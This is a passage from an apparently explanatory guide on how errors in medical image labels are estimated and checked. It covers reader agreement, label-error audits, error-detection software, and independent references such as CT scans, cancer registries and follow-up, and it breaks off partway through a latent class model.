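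The network's predictions explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and the researchers could not tell which features of the knee it was using. Not knowing the features is a weakness because a network can learn things about patients that are unrelated to their joints. Dartmouth Health reports that models trained on radiographs from the same archive could "predict" whether people avoided beer or refried beans. The pain researchers checked that the network was not just recognising race, body weight or the clinic, but they could not check every characteristic it might have been using.

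The Kellgren-Lawrence grade is still useful. *Radiographic Knee Osteoarthritis and Knee Pain* found a strong association between radiographic osteoarthritis and pain across five racial and ethnic populations, even in knees with mild disease. It also notes that mood, past experience and sensitivity to pain affect what people report. This makes pain a noisy label for joint damage and the grade a noisy label for pain. Developers should choose between them according to the target condition, because having more radiologists grade the same knees would not make the grade a measure of pain.

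### When readers help to define the right answer

Comparing an AI system with human readers can be circular if a reader's own vote counts towards the reference standard. For example, if three people each toss a coin, each person will match the majority 75% of the time, because a person is outvoted only if both others get the opposite result. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.5, even though the tosses are independent.

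In REVEAL-CXR, Wei and colleagues compared each radiologist with a majority that included that radiologist's own vote, which inflates kappa. Their overall kappa of 0.62, which they describe as substantial agreement, therefore overstates how well the radiologists agreed. For airspace opacity, a general term for filled air spaces, kappa was 0.48, but readers answering at random would have scored about 0.43 because the finding was so common. Agreement on the rarer findings was much better than chance. For pneumothorax, kappa was 0.75, compared with about 0.23 for random answers.

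The problem is worse when the AI system's own output helps determine the correct answer. Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, criticise a study that compared commercial software with 11 veterinary radiologists on 50 sets of dog and cat radiographs. The study based the correct answer on the median opinion of the radiologists who had read the case (fewer than six on average) and the software's output. When the radiologists split evenly, the software's answer could be counted as the correct one. The study also used agreement among all the readers, including the software, to decide which cases were ambiguous.

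*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, which tested an algorithm in a national screening programme, has a milder form of the problem. If the algorithm and the regional grader agreed and nobody had adjudicated the image, their shared grade became the reference standard. This saves specialists a lot of time and favours neither the algorithm nor the grader. But if both missed the same disease, both are counted as correct, which overstates their sensitivity.

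The simplest solution is to compare the algorithm with readers who did not help set the reference standard. In *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*, three specialists set the standard and nine other readers were compared with the algorithm. Steiner and Shetty also describe four radiologists who read the test images separately from the adjudication panel. Krause and colleagues compared their algorithm with both independent ophthalmologists and the specialists who had set the standard, but the specialists had the advantage of being scored against a standard they had helped set. A developer with only one panel can score each member against the other members' votes, and score the AI system against those same votes.

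Using a separate panel doesn't remove errors that human readers share. As with the Swedish prostate scans, a cancer that only the AI system detects would count as a false positive. If the system has learned the panel's mistakes from similar readers' labels, it would also get credit for repeating them. Detecting either problem requires evidence that does not come from readers.

### Whether to keep the disagreement

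If three of five radiologists see pneumonia, a developer can record "positive" or 0.6. The 0.6 is a soft label, which Abdalla and Fine recommend using where appropriate. It lets the model learn that this image is less certain than one on which all five agreed. For pneumonia, 0.6 is more accurate than "positive" because another panel could easily have reversed the majority.

But readers can disagree for reasons other than ambiguity. In the retinopathy study, many split votes occurred because one specialist saw a small lesion that the others overlooked. A soft label of 0.33 would be misleading in those cases, because the lesion was present and everyone agreed after looking again. The specialists who used a different referral zone were answering a slightly different question, and averaging their answers would have hidden this. Soft labels are most useful when readers still disagree after discussing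 the image.

Agreement among only a few readers is an imprecise measure of how clear-cut an image is. Suppose that half of all radiologists would call a certain image positive. Three radiologists chosen at random will still all agree one time in four, making the image look clear-cut when it isn't.

Someone eventually has to settle on a yes-or-no answer for a disputed image, both to decide whether to give the patient antibiotics and to calculate a model's sensitivity and specificity. Leaving disputed images out of the test set gives a score for easy cases only. A better approach is to store every reader's original answer, choose the rule for the final label before testing the model, and report the score separately for unanimous and split images. REVEAL-CXR makes part of this possible because it records whether two or all three radiologists fully agreed with each set of labels. With the individual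 readings, later users could also apply a different rule or discover that one reader had used a different definition.

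## Estimating how many labels are wrong

A developer who cannot have experts re-read every image can have them re-read a random sample and use the results to estimate the error rate in the whole dataset. This kind of audit works for findings that an expert can see in the image. It can't show whether a lung nodule was cancer, and it won't reveal mistakes that the experts share with the people who made the labels.

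### Designing an audit

The developer needs a written definition of each label before anyone re-reads an image. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) audited a dataset of 400,000 scanned business documents. The dataset's creators had never defined its 16 categories, and cheques appeared under both "budget" and "invoice", so the team could not call either label wrong until it had made a rule. A chest radiograph dataset needs similar rules, for example on whether "pneumothorax" still applies once a drain has removed the air.

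The developer then draws one random sample from the images with positive labels and another from those with negative labels. Re-reading only the positives would show how many are false but would not reveal missed disease. MURA is a Stanford dataset of 40,561 arm and shoulder radiographs labelled "normal" or "abnormal". Its team checked the reports of 100 abnormal cases and found degenerative joint disease (worn joints) in 35, which gave the impression that the labels covered the condition. Oakden-Rayner later found many worn joints among the images labelled "normal", which the team had not checked.

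A sample with repeated images of the same patients is less informative than one with the same number of images, each from a different patient. In ChestX-ray14, 43% of patients had more than one radiograph, and these patients contributed 84% of the images. If reports on one patient keep omitting the same enlarged heart, ten of that patient's radiographs provide little more evidence about the labels than one. A developer can allow for this by calculating the margin of error from the number of patients, not the number of images.

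The readers should not see the old labels, and the two samples should be mixed so that the readers cannot guess them. Rafferty and Rajan showed two experts the labels on 120 images each from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert and asked whether they agreed. Each expert agreed with fewer than 60%, and even that figure may be too high because seeing the labels may have swayed them towards agreeing. The Colombian audit of MIMIC-CXR had a similar weakness, because its readers saw the original reports.

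Someone also has to adjudicate the disagreements, because readers' own mistakes can outnumber the errors they are looking for. A reader who wrongly sees a finding in 2% of healthy images would overturn about four of 200 correct negative labels. Larson and Leach's project lead reviewed every label that an annotator had rejected or was unsure about, plus a sample of the accepted ones. In a medical audit, the adjudicator should not know which answer came from the dataset.

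Error rates need to be reported separately for each finding and patient group. Larson and Leach found that 10.5% of labels were wrong overall, but the rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. In a hospital dataset, the rate could differ just as much between intensive care patients and outpatients.

### What 400 re-readings can show

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 images, 1,000 of them with a positive label for some finding. Readers re-examine 200 images from each group, with these invented results:

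| | Labelled positive | Labelled negative |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the dataset | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Re-read | 200 | 200 |
| Finding present on re-reading | 160 (80%) | 6 (3%) |
| Estimated images with the finding | 800 | 270 |

About 1,070 images therefore show the finding, and 800 of them have a positive label, so the labels have a sensitivity of about 75%. Of the 8,930 images without the finding, 8,730 have a negative label, so the specificity is about 98%. This is the Begg-Greenes calculation again, with the label in place of the test and the re-reading in place of the biopsy. Its main assumption holds because the developer chose the re-read images at random within each group.

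Readers disagreed with 46 of the 400 sampled labels, or 11.5%, but positive labels make up half of the sample and only a tenth of the dataset. After weighting positive and negative labels by their shares of the dataset, the estimate is 470 wrong labels in 10,000, or 4.7%.

Both counts come from samples, so they have margins of error. The next table gives a 95% interval for each count and the label sensitivities consistent with that interval if the other count is exactly right.

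| Audit result | 95% interval | Label sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 160 of 200 positive labels confirmed | 74% to 85% | 73% to 76% |
| 6 of 200 negative labels overturned | 1.4% to 6.4% | 58% to 87% |

Almost all the uncertainty about sensitivity comes from the six overturned negatives. Each re-read negative represents 45 images in the dataset, while each re-read positive represents five. One more overturned negative would lower the estimated sensitivity from 75% to 72%. Specificity stays at 97% or 98% across both intervals.

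Missed disease therefore takes the most reading time to estimate. If the readers re-examined 1,100 negatives and overturned 33, again 3%, they would have spent most of their time confirming that normal images were normal, and sensitivity could still lie anywhere from 68% to 81%.

Label errors are even harder to estimate when the finding is rare. Suppose only 100 of the 10,000 images have a positive label, 80 of those are correct, and readers find no missed cases among 200 negatives. The interval for missed cases still reaches 1.9%, or about 187 of the 9,900 negatives, so label sensitivity could be as low as 30%.

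### Oakden-Rayner's review of two public datasets

In 2019, Oakden-Rayner re-read samples from ChestX-ray14 and MURA. For ChestX-ray14, he took 50 images from each label group and checked only whether the labelled finding was present. He applied two rules, a permissive one that accepted any plausible sign of the finding and a stricter one closer to normal clinical practice. The last column below gives the values the dataset's creators published.

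| Label | Correct, permissive rule | Correct, clinical rule | Published value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernia | 94% | 78% | – |
| Atelectasis | 80% | 50% | 99% |
| Oedema | 76% | 40% | – |
| Pleural effusion | 74% | 70% | 93% |
| Cardiomegaly | 70% | 52% | 100% |
| Pneumonia | 60% | 50% | 66% |
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% | – |
| Normal | 76% | 62% | 87% |

The published values are higher mainly because they measure how well the report labeller read text, in a different collection of reports. The estimate also depends heavily on the definition used. In Oakden-Rayner's two columns for oedema, the same radiologist, looking at the same 50 images, accepted 76% of the labels under one definition and 40% under the other.

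Emphysema usually means damaged air sacs in the lung, but "subcutaneous emphysema" is air trapped under the skin. The emphysema labels failed because the keyword program did not separate the two, and 86% of the images labelled "emphysema" showed air under the skin.

The reviewer checked images only for the label they already had, so he could not measure how many cases of each disease the labels had missed. Hernia labels had the highest share correct, yet he noticed many unlabelled hernias while browsing the dataset. He checked only fifty images per label, so the share of correct cardiomegaly labels, which he estimated at 70%, could be anywhere from 56% to 81%. He was also the only reader, and he worked from images with reduced contrast in which the area behind the heart was often plain white.

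His audit of MURA was better designed. He re-read 714 randomly selected examinations without knowing their labels, so he could measure both kinds of error. The labels had a sensitivity of 92% for fractures, 85% for implanted hardware and 60% for degenerative joint disease. Stanford's radiologists had assigned the labels while reporting each case, with no definition of "abnormal". The Stanford team told him that many of the radiologists had taken "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age. If so, many of the missed cases of degenerative joint disease reflect a different definition rather than careless reading. He couldn't test this because the dataset does not include patients' ages.

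Specificity was lowest for shoulders, at 64%, and he found no clear pattern in the false positives. (The paper gives an overall specificity of 75%, but its figures for the separate body regions imply about 80%.)

### Different conditions under one label

A label can be correct for most images and still combine cases that differ in ways that matter to patients. In ChestX-ray14, for example, many of the pneumothorax cases have a chest drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports that a widely copied model had an AUC for pneumothorax of 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

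They tried three ways of finding such subsets. One was to have a radiologist label subsets of the test images in advance. This showed that a hip fracture model with an overall sensitivity of 98% detected only 90% of subtle fractures, but it can only find subsets that somebody has thought of. Another was to look through a model's mistakes, where they noticed that the pneumothoraces it missed often had no drain. This depends on the reviewer spotting the pattern, and a rare subset may produce too few mistakes for a pattern to appear.

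They also used software to group the images by the model's internal features, then compared the groups' error rates. Among pneumothorax cases, 84% of the images in the low-error group had drains, compared with 17% in the high-error group. On MURA, the groups barely differed in how many images showed hardware or worn joints.

Two recent papers deal with weaknesses of this automated search. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that networks learn to ignore variation that seems irrelevant to their task, so their internal features may not reflect differences in how the images were taken. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) addresses datasets that lack the patient information needed to define subgroups. A simpler option during an audit is for the reader, who already has the image open, to record whether there is a drain and how large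 the pneumothorax is.

### A skin dataset checked by a crowd

In 2025, researchers published an audit of all 16,574 images in Fitzpatrick17k, a public collection of skin photographs. They recruited 933 people through an app that runs medical image labelling contests, and each image received about ten votes on whether its diagnosis was clearly wrong. They told voters to accept a diagnosis that was unlikely but possible. A statistical model weighted the voters by their estimated skill, much as Dawid and Skene's method does. By this measure, 5,346 labels (32%) were wrong. Another 4% of the images were irrelevant or unusable, including pictures of laboratory equipment, and 21% were near-duplicates.

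The 32% estimate is probably too high. Three dermatologists checked 400 of the images, 20 from each of 20 bands of the crowd's score, and a majority judged only 33 labels clearly wrong. The crowd's results would count at least 80 of those 400 labels as errors, so the dermatologists confirmed at most about 40% of them. The dermatologists also did not agree closely with one another, scoring 0.42 on a measure similar to kappa. More votes make the crowd's opinion more precise, but they can't correct its errors on diagnoses that most voters don't know well.

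### Software that looks for suspect labels

Because most re-readings confirm the old label, developers would like software to tell them which images to check. The best-known method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) set out in *Confident Learning*. It splits the dataset into parts, trains a model on all but one and has the model predict labels for the part left out. After repeating this for every part, it has a set of probabilities for each image from a model that never saw that image's label. It then calculates a threshold for each class:

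threshold for class j = average predicted probability of j among images labelled j

An image is suspect if the model's probability for a class other than its label reaches that class's threshold. Suppose the model gives images labelled "pneumonia" an average pneumonia probability of 0.70, which becomes the threshold for that class. The method would flag an image labelled "normal" with a pneumonia probability of 0.75, but not one with 0.60, although both probabilities are above 0.5. Separate thresholds allow for a model that tends to assign higher probabilities to some classes than to others.

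The method also uses the number of images flagged in each direction to estimate how many labels of each class are wrong. The estimate assumes class-dependent noise, but labels from radiology reports can violate this assumption, as Kobayashi and colleagues found with enlarged hearts.

Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) describe a Bayesian alternative, ALED, in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*. They argue that a network's final output is easily distorted by wrong training labels, while its internal features still separate the true classes. ALED takes those features, reduces them to a few dimensions and fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class, using a method that outliers hardly affect. It then compares how well each image fits the two distributions:

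likelihood ratio = fit to the other class / fit to the labelled class

The default setting flags an image when this ratio is above 2. To test the method, Chaudhry and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels at random in four small public datasets. These are the shares of flipped labels that each method found with one of the two pretrained networks they used:

| Dataset | Confident learning | ALED |
|---|---|---|
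| Pneumonia on chest radiographs | 42% | 85% |
| Blood cells | 29% | 91% |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 14% | 47% |
| Breast ultrasound | 0% | 7% |

ALED found more of the errors in every dataset, though it found almost none in the breast set, which had only 546 training images. On the retinal images, about two-thirds of the labels it flagged were correct. ALED's advantage shrank when the networks were not pretrained. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

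Randomly flipped labels are also the easiest errors to detect, because they follow no pattern a model could learn. *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (2026), which tracks how a network's error on each retinal photograph changes during training, also relied on labels that researchers had changed deliberately. On the real errors in Fitzpatrick17k, confident learning had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, and the best method tested reached 0.58. The crowd's unreliable verdicts may explain part of these low scores, but neither method exceeded an AUC of 0.56 when measured against the dermatologists' verdicts on the 400 images.

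Systematic errors are especially hard for these methods to detect, because the model learns them. In Larson and Leach's collection, a page reading "image not available online" was usually labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers they trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for every such page in the test set. The emphysema labels in ChestX-ray14 could cause the same problem. A model trained on them would learn to label air under the skin as emphysema, and the few patients with lung emphysema could then appear mislabelled.

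Software can also flag correct labels on unusual cases. A pneumothorax without a drain tends to get a low score from a model that has learned to recognise drains, so its label looks suspect. Deleting every flagged image without checking would remove some of the cases that matter most.

### Why a sample of suspects gives no error rate

If software for finding label errors works, the images it flags are mislabelled more often than the rest, so their error rate is a poor estimate of the rate in the whole dataset. Guo (2026) measured the difference in *Hard or Mislabeled?* using ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs whose 50,000 validation images people have relabelled twice. Of the images that all 66 tested models got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Correcting those images would fix only about a fifth of all the wrong labels.

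A developer can still use suspects to estimate an error rate by also sampling the images that the software did not flag, then weighting the two groups by size. Suppose software flags 900 of the 9,000 negative labels in the earlier example:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Negative labels | 900 | 8,100 |
| Re-read | 150 | 150 |
| Overturned | 36 (24%) | 1 (0.7%) |
| Estimated missed cases | 216 | 54 |

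The weighted total is 270 missed cases, or 3% of the negatives. Pooling the two samples would instead give 37 errors in 300, or 12%, and an estimate of 1,110 missed cases. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the one overturned label in the unflagged group, which could represent about 10 to 300 missed cases. The developer should therefore use more of the re-readings on that group.

If reviewers check only the images that software flags, the errors they confirm give only a minimum for the dataset's total. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, people checked the labels that confident learning flagged in ten image, text and audio datasets, so the paper's counts omit any errors the software missed. A ranked list of suspected errors is more useful for repairing a dataset than for estimating its error rate. In *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks*, Gröger, Lionetti and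 colleagues (2023) had dermatologists confirm suspected problems in six skin image datasets until a stopping rule ended the search.

Even a random sample can slightly underestimate the error rate. Larson and Leach sampled 16,000 of their training documents and estimated that 8.1% had wrong labels, not counting documents that fitted two categories. When they later reviewed every document, the figure for the training data was 9.0%. They suggest that readers notice some errors only after seeing many similar cases.

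### How unchecked labels reach later studies

ChestX-ray14's documentation gives an expected label accuracy of more than 90%. By 2019, dozens of teams had published results on it or on MURA, and many of them had no radiologist who could have pointed out labeling errors.

In *Early Lung Cancer Detection via AI-Enhanced CT Image Processing Software*, Silos-Sánchez, Ruiz-Vanoye and colleagues (2025) trained models to detect lung cancer on a public collection of CT scans from 160 patients and tested them on another from 110 patients. They considered the labels reliable because both datasets were designed for research and teaching, and their documentation said that qualified professionals had confirmed the diagnoses. They did not re-annotate the scans or have a radiologist review the labels. They state that the test dataset "contains correctly classified images" and treat agreement with its labels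 as evidence that the system's outputs are sound.

The study did not check the error rate of its labels, so the reported accuracy of more than 90% measures only agreement with those labels. The labels may well be good, since the training collection includes pathology-confirmed cancers. But later papers that cite the result will probably repeat the accuracy without mentioning that the error rate was not checked.

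Some checks don't require anyone to reread the images. *GIST* (2023) compared some of the labels in Fitzpatrick17k with the diagnoses on the dermatology website that supplied the images, and found several mismatches, including a cyst labelled as the wrong type. For the lung scans, the equivalent would be to look up each patient's biopsy result.

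## Checking labels against independent sources

To find the label errors that an audit by re-reading misses, a developer needs a different kind of evidence, such as a CT scan, a blood test or a cancer diagnosis made two years later. This evidence will also contain errors, but it counts as independent if they have different causes from the label errors, so that the two sources are unlikely to be wrong about the same patients.

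### How shared errors hide missed disease

Suppose that 1,000 patients in a dataset have a disease, and that the labels and a second source each identify 800 of them, with no false positives. If their errors are unrelated, the second source finds 80% of the 800 patients with a positive label, so 640 patients appear in both. A developer who does not know the true total can estimate it from this overlap:

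estimated cases = (found by labels × found by second source) / found by both

The result is 800 × 800 / 640, or 1,000, which is correct. Biologists use the same formula to estimate how many fish live in a lake.

Now suppose that both sources tend to miss the same patients, perhaps those with mild disease, and that the overlap is 780. The formula gives 820, which is also the number of patients found by at least one source. The developer would conclude that both sources together had missed nobody, when they had missed 180 patients. The labels would appear to have a sensitivity of 780 / 800, or 97.5%, when the true figure is 80%.

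Two programs that label the same radiology reports share the errors in those reports. Chandrashekar, Goethert and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification*, ran CheXpert and CheXbert on the reports of 91,020 outpatient examinations from the Veterans Health Administration in Boston and treated disagreement as a sign of unreliable labels. The two programs disagreed about atelectasis on only 0.7% of examinations. This is good evidence that the reports were clearly worded but no evidence that they were correct, because both programs would miss any collapse the radiologist had overlooked.

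### CT as a check on chest radiographs

At Seoul National University Hospital, 478 emergency patients with fever or respiratory symptoms had a chest radiograph and a CT scan on the same day. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a text model to extract labels from the radiologists' radiograph reports, then compared the labels with thoracic radiologists' CT findings. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's counts.

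| Finding | Patients with it on CT | Share of these with a positive label | Positive labels that CT confirmed | Negative labels that CT contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 257 | 61% | 83% | 35% |
| Pleural effusion | 202 | 43% | 93% | 30% |
| Nodule or mass | 112 | 21% | 68% | 20% |
| Emphysema | 84 | 6% | 100% (5 of 5) | 17% |
| Cardiomegaly | 75 | 21% | 70% | 13% |
| Pneumothorax | 9 | 78% | 88% (7 of 8) | 0.4% |

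Positive labels for effusion were nearly always right, but the labels missed more than half of the effusions. The table alone does not explain why. The radiograph may not have shown the fluid, or the radiologist may have overlooked it or left it out of the report (the median report was five words long).

Lim and colleagues also ran five AI models on the same radiographs, which helps to separate these explanations. One model, MedVersa, reported 52 of the 75 enlarged hearts, with false alarms in 51 of the 403 other patients, while the radiologists mentioned only 16 in their reports. Most of the enlarged hearts must therefore have left some trace on the radiograph, and the radiologists either did not mention them or used a higher threshold. CT also showed fluid in the sac around the heart in 59 patients, but the radiologists reported none of these cases and the best AI model found three, so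 a chest radiograph probably cannot support a label for that condition.

The comparison is not fully independent. Some radiologists may have finalised the radiograph report after the CT scan was available, which would make the labels look better than they were. But a national doctors' strike during part of the study left the remaining radiologists overworked, which may have made their reports worse than usual.

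*CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, which compared an AI system with an emergency physician, used a more independent reference. The radiologists who wrote the CT reports worked on a separate computer system that did not display the AI output. This protects a test of the AI system, but checking radiograph labels in the same way would also require CT readers who had not seen the radiograph report.

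CT also introduces verification bias, because doctors order it for patients who worry them. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* included only patients with a CT scan from the same visit. Its labels should be very accurate, but they provide little information about patients whose radiograph looked so clear that nobody ordered a scan.

If the target condition is a sign visible on the radiograph, a positive CT scan is not enough to assign the label, because the radiograph may not show what CT shows. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues therefore had radiologists check each radiograph to decide whether the CT finding was visible there. They excluded findings that were not visible instead of counting them as negative, so marking them did not affect an AI tool's score. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* applied the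 same scheme in two countries. The scheme is vulnerable to hindsight bias, because a radiologist who has just seen a nodule on CT will find a faint shadow on the radiograph more easily than one who has not. Some findings labelled visible may therefore be impossible to detect from the radiograph alone.

### Laboratory tests, operations and later scans

A laboratory test can fail because someone took the sample badly or too early, but these errors are unrelated to how an image looks. The test is therefore a good check on images, provided that the developer knows how often it fails. *Role of Chest Computed Tomography*, a review of COVID-19 tests, describes a study of 1,014 patients with suspected infection. In 308 of them (30%), CT suggested COVID-19 but the swab was negative. In another 21, the swab was positive but the CT scan was normal.

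Changing all 308 CT labels to match the swabs would be a mistake, because a swab can miss an infection. The same review describes 51 patients who eventually tested positive, 36 (71%) on the first swab, 12 on the second and three on the third or fourth. This group excludes patients whose swabs were all negative, so the true sensitivity of one swab was probably lower. The negative CT labels of the 21 patients with normal scans may not be errors either, since someone can have the infection without pneumonia. Those labels are correct if they mean "no signs of pneumonia on CT".

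For many conditions, no single test decides the diagnosis, so doctors weigh all the available evidence. *Diagnostic imaging modalities in Dyspnoea and suspected acute heart failure* (2026) pooled studies of chest radiographs and found a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 91% for acute heart failure. But in 83% of those studies, the reference standard had a high or unclear risk of bias. If the doctors who make the final diagnosis have seen the radiograph, they can repeat its errors, which makes the radiograph look more accurate than it is.

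A surgeon who opens the abdomen can see whether the appendix is inflamed, which is better evidence than any scan. But the surgeon has usually read the scan report, so the finding is not fully independent of it. Most patients with a clear scan never have the operation, so surgical findings are much better at exposing false positive labels than missed disease.

Later scans, which are often already in the archive, can help check a label. A fracture too fine to see on the day of the injury may show up two weeks later as healing bone, and a "tumour" that disappears after antibiotics was probably an infection. But a later scan of the same type can lead to the same mistake, for example when dense breast tissue hides a tumour on successive mammograms. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* accepted a mammogram as negative only if the woman's next two screening rounds were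 also negative, a follow-up of up to six years. The study also counted cancers diagnosed between rounds, so it did not depend on mammograms alone.

### Diagnosis codes in the Veterans study

Chandrashekar and colleagues also compared their report-derived labels with the diagnosis codes in the veterans' records. For nine findings, they looked for a related code within a week before or after the radiograph. Positive labels for pneumonia and oedema mostly had a matching code, and those for pleural effusion and pneumothorax often did. For effusion, the ratio of positive to negative labels was about ten times higher when a code was present than when it was absent.

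The agreement is hard to turn into an error rate because Chandrashekar and colleagues left out patients who had the diagnosis at some other time, and these patients would have supplied many of the mismatches. They also write that two-thirds of effusion diagnoses had no positive radiology report, but the caption of the chart they take this from defines the measure the other way round, as the share of positive reports with a diagnosis. If the text is right, the labels missed most coded effusions. If the caption is right, most reported effusions never received a code. They describe their choice of codes as exploratory.

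Even perfect agreement between diagnosis codes and labels taken from radiology reports would not prove the labels right, because the two may not be independent. A doctor who reads "left lower lobe pneumonia" in the report may then enter the code for pneumonia, so if the radiologist was wrong, both the label and the code are wrong. A code entered before the radiograph may not be independent either, because the doctor may have written the same suspicion on the request, where the radiologist read it before looking at the image.

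The codes are more useful for checking the report labeller. A doctor who reads "no evidence of pneumonia" will not code pneumonia, but a program may miss the negation, so the doctor's code and the program's label are wrong for different reasons. In this study, CheXbert's labels matched the codes better than CheXpert's, by between a few per cent and 20%. This is reasonable evidence that CheXbert labelled these reports more accurately, but it does not show that the reports were right about the patients.

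### Cancer registries and follow-up

A cancer registry collects every cancer diagnosis in a region or country, whichever hospital made it. Norwegian law has required cancer reporting since 1952, and according to *Breast cancer mortality among women who have attended BreastScreen Norway, 1996–2023*, the country's registry receives reports from clinicians, pathologists and hospitals as well as death certificates. Only 0.2% of the cancers in the registry are recorded from a death certificate alone, so very few go unreported until the patient dies.

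Registries are most valuable for finding interval cancers, which come to light after a screening examination that led to no cancer diagnosis and before the next screening round. A woman with an interval cancer usually notices a lump and sees her doctor, so the diagnosis does not depend on the radiologists who read her screening mammogram.

*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial product on 1,017,208 examinations from the Norwegian screening programme, which invites women aged 50 to 69 every two years. The examinations took place between 2004 and 2021. Radiologists' recalls led to 5,977 cancer diagnoses, and 24 months of follow-up added 1,812 interval cancers.

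If the labels had come only from the screening visits, those 1,812 examinations would have counted as healthy. They make up 23% of all cancers but only 0.18% of the examinations without a screen-detected cancer, so an audit of 1,000 random negatives would include about two. Counting them as cancers lowered the AI system's AUC from 0.974 to 0.921. When the system flagged the 3% of examinations with the highest scores, it caught 81.5% of the screen-detected cancers but only 67.0% of all cancers.

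The registry also corrected errors in the other direction. The flagged examinations included 344 that preceded an interval cancer, all of which would have counted as false alarms without follow-up. Both radiologists had scored 226 of these as normal.

Short follow-up finds only some of the missed cancers. The Dutch data behind *Quantification of masking risk in screening mammography with volumetric breast density maps* include 836 screen-detected cancers and 275 interval cancers within 24 months, but only 113 of the 275 appeared in the first 12 months. The programme's estimated sensitivity would be 88% with one year of follow-up and 75% with two. The interval share also differs between programmes. The Swedish cohort of *A Multi-million Mammography Image Dataset and Population-Based Screening Cohort* has 1,182,733 examinations, and 1,938 of its 6,641 cancers (29%) were interval cancers.

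*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's AI system on mammograms from 115,973 women with up to 39 months of follow-up. British women attend screening every three years, so the follow-up was long enough to include cancers found at the next round. The middle row of the table combines the paper's separate results.

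| Cancers counted as positive | Number | AI system's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected | 876 | 91% |
| Screen-detected and interval | 1,212 | about 73% |
| Screen-detected, interval and next-round | 2,001 | 54% |

Every row used the same system and threshold. A buyer comparing this product with another would need to know which cancers each study counted.

Records can have gaps even in a national programme. Kelly and colleagues found the local databases lacked some interval cancers, so they added known cases at random until each service matched its nationally reported rate. They also replaced most younger women who had no later screening visit. This made the negative labels more reliable but left out some women who rarely attend, who may differ from the rest.

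Matching images to registry records can also introduce errors. *Use of population-based cancer registry data to evaluate organized breast cancer screening*, a review of European studies, found that most linked data through unique personal identifiers, while some older or regional studies matched people by name and address. If a woman changes her name after the mammogram and is then diagnosed with cancer, name matching may miss the diagnosis and leave her image with a negative label. The same can happen if she moves abroad before the diagnosis.

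### Disease that was not there yet

A cancer diagnosis in 2026 does not prove that a mammogram from 2023 showed cancer. The tumour may have been too small to see, or may not have existed yet.

Some datasets convert dates directly into labels. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models* treats a cancer as screen-detected if the diagnosis came within 60 days of the mammogram and as an interval cancer if it came between 60 and 729 days, unless the woman had another screening examination in between. The rule is easy to apply to thousands of women, but if a woman's biopsy is delayed until day 70, her cancer counts as one that screening missed.

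A more careful method is to look at the old images again. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), two radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers and sorted them into true negatives, minimal signs and false negatives.

Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, did a similar review of mammograms taken four and two years before screening found cancer in 61 women. At the place where the cancer later appeared, the radiologists saw nothing in 44 of the 61 mammograms from four years before and in 29 of the 61 from two years before. The review probably overstates how much was visible, because the radiologists knew where to look and the team had chosen women whose earlier mammograms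 had both received high scores from an AI model.

One of the AI models had marked the correct spot four years early in 26 of the 43 women it selected, and the radiologists judged 13 of those 26 mammograms to be true negatives. Some of the marks may have been correct by chance. Others may reflect early changes that radiologists do not recognise, in which case a mammogram judged to show "nothing visible" can still contain signs that a model detects.

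How often a system marks the correct breast gives a rough idea of how many of its flags are luck. Kelly and colleagues' system flagged 25% of the women whose cancer emerged at the next screening round, and 86% of these flags were on the correct breast. A random mark would fall on the wrong breast about half the time. If the 14% of flags on the wrong breast were all accidental, a similar number probably landed on the correct breast by chance, which leaves about 70% that may have picked up something real.

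How to label such an image depends on what the model is for. All 61 early mammograms are positive if the model predicts who will develop cancer within four years. If it marks tumours for a radiologist, most of them are negative or uncertain, and labelling them positive would train the model to mark healthy-looking tissue.

### Estimating accuracy when no source is reliable

When every available source is too unreliable to serve as the truth, a latent class model can treat the true state as unknown and estimate it from the pattern of agreement between sources. The Dawid-Skene method for weighting readers is one example. In 1980, Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that two tests are enough for such a model if a developer applies both to two groups of patients with different prevalence.

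Suppose that 2,000 intensive care patients and 2,000 outpatients each have a report-derived label for pneumonia and a laboratory test. The counts are invented.

| | Intensive care | Outpatients |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 565 | 121 |
| Only the label positive | 335 | 219 |
| Only the laboratory test positive | 185 | 109 |
| Both negative | 915 | 1,551 |

For each group, the model writes the expected share of every row in terms of the unknown quantities. The share with both positive, for example, is

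π × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂)

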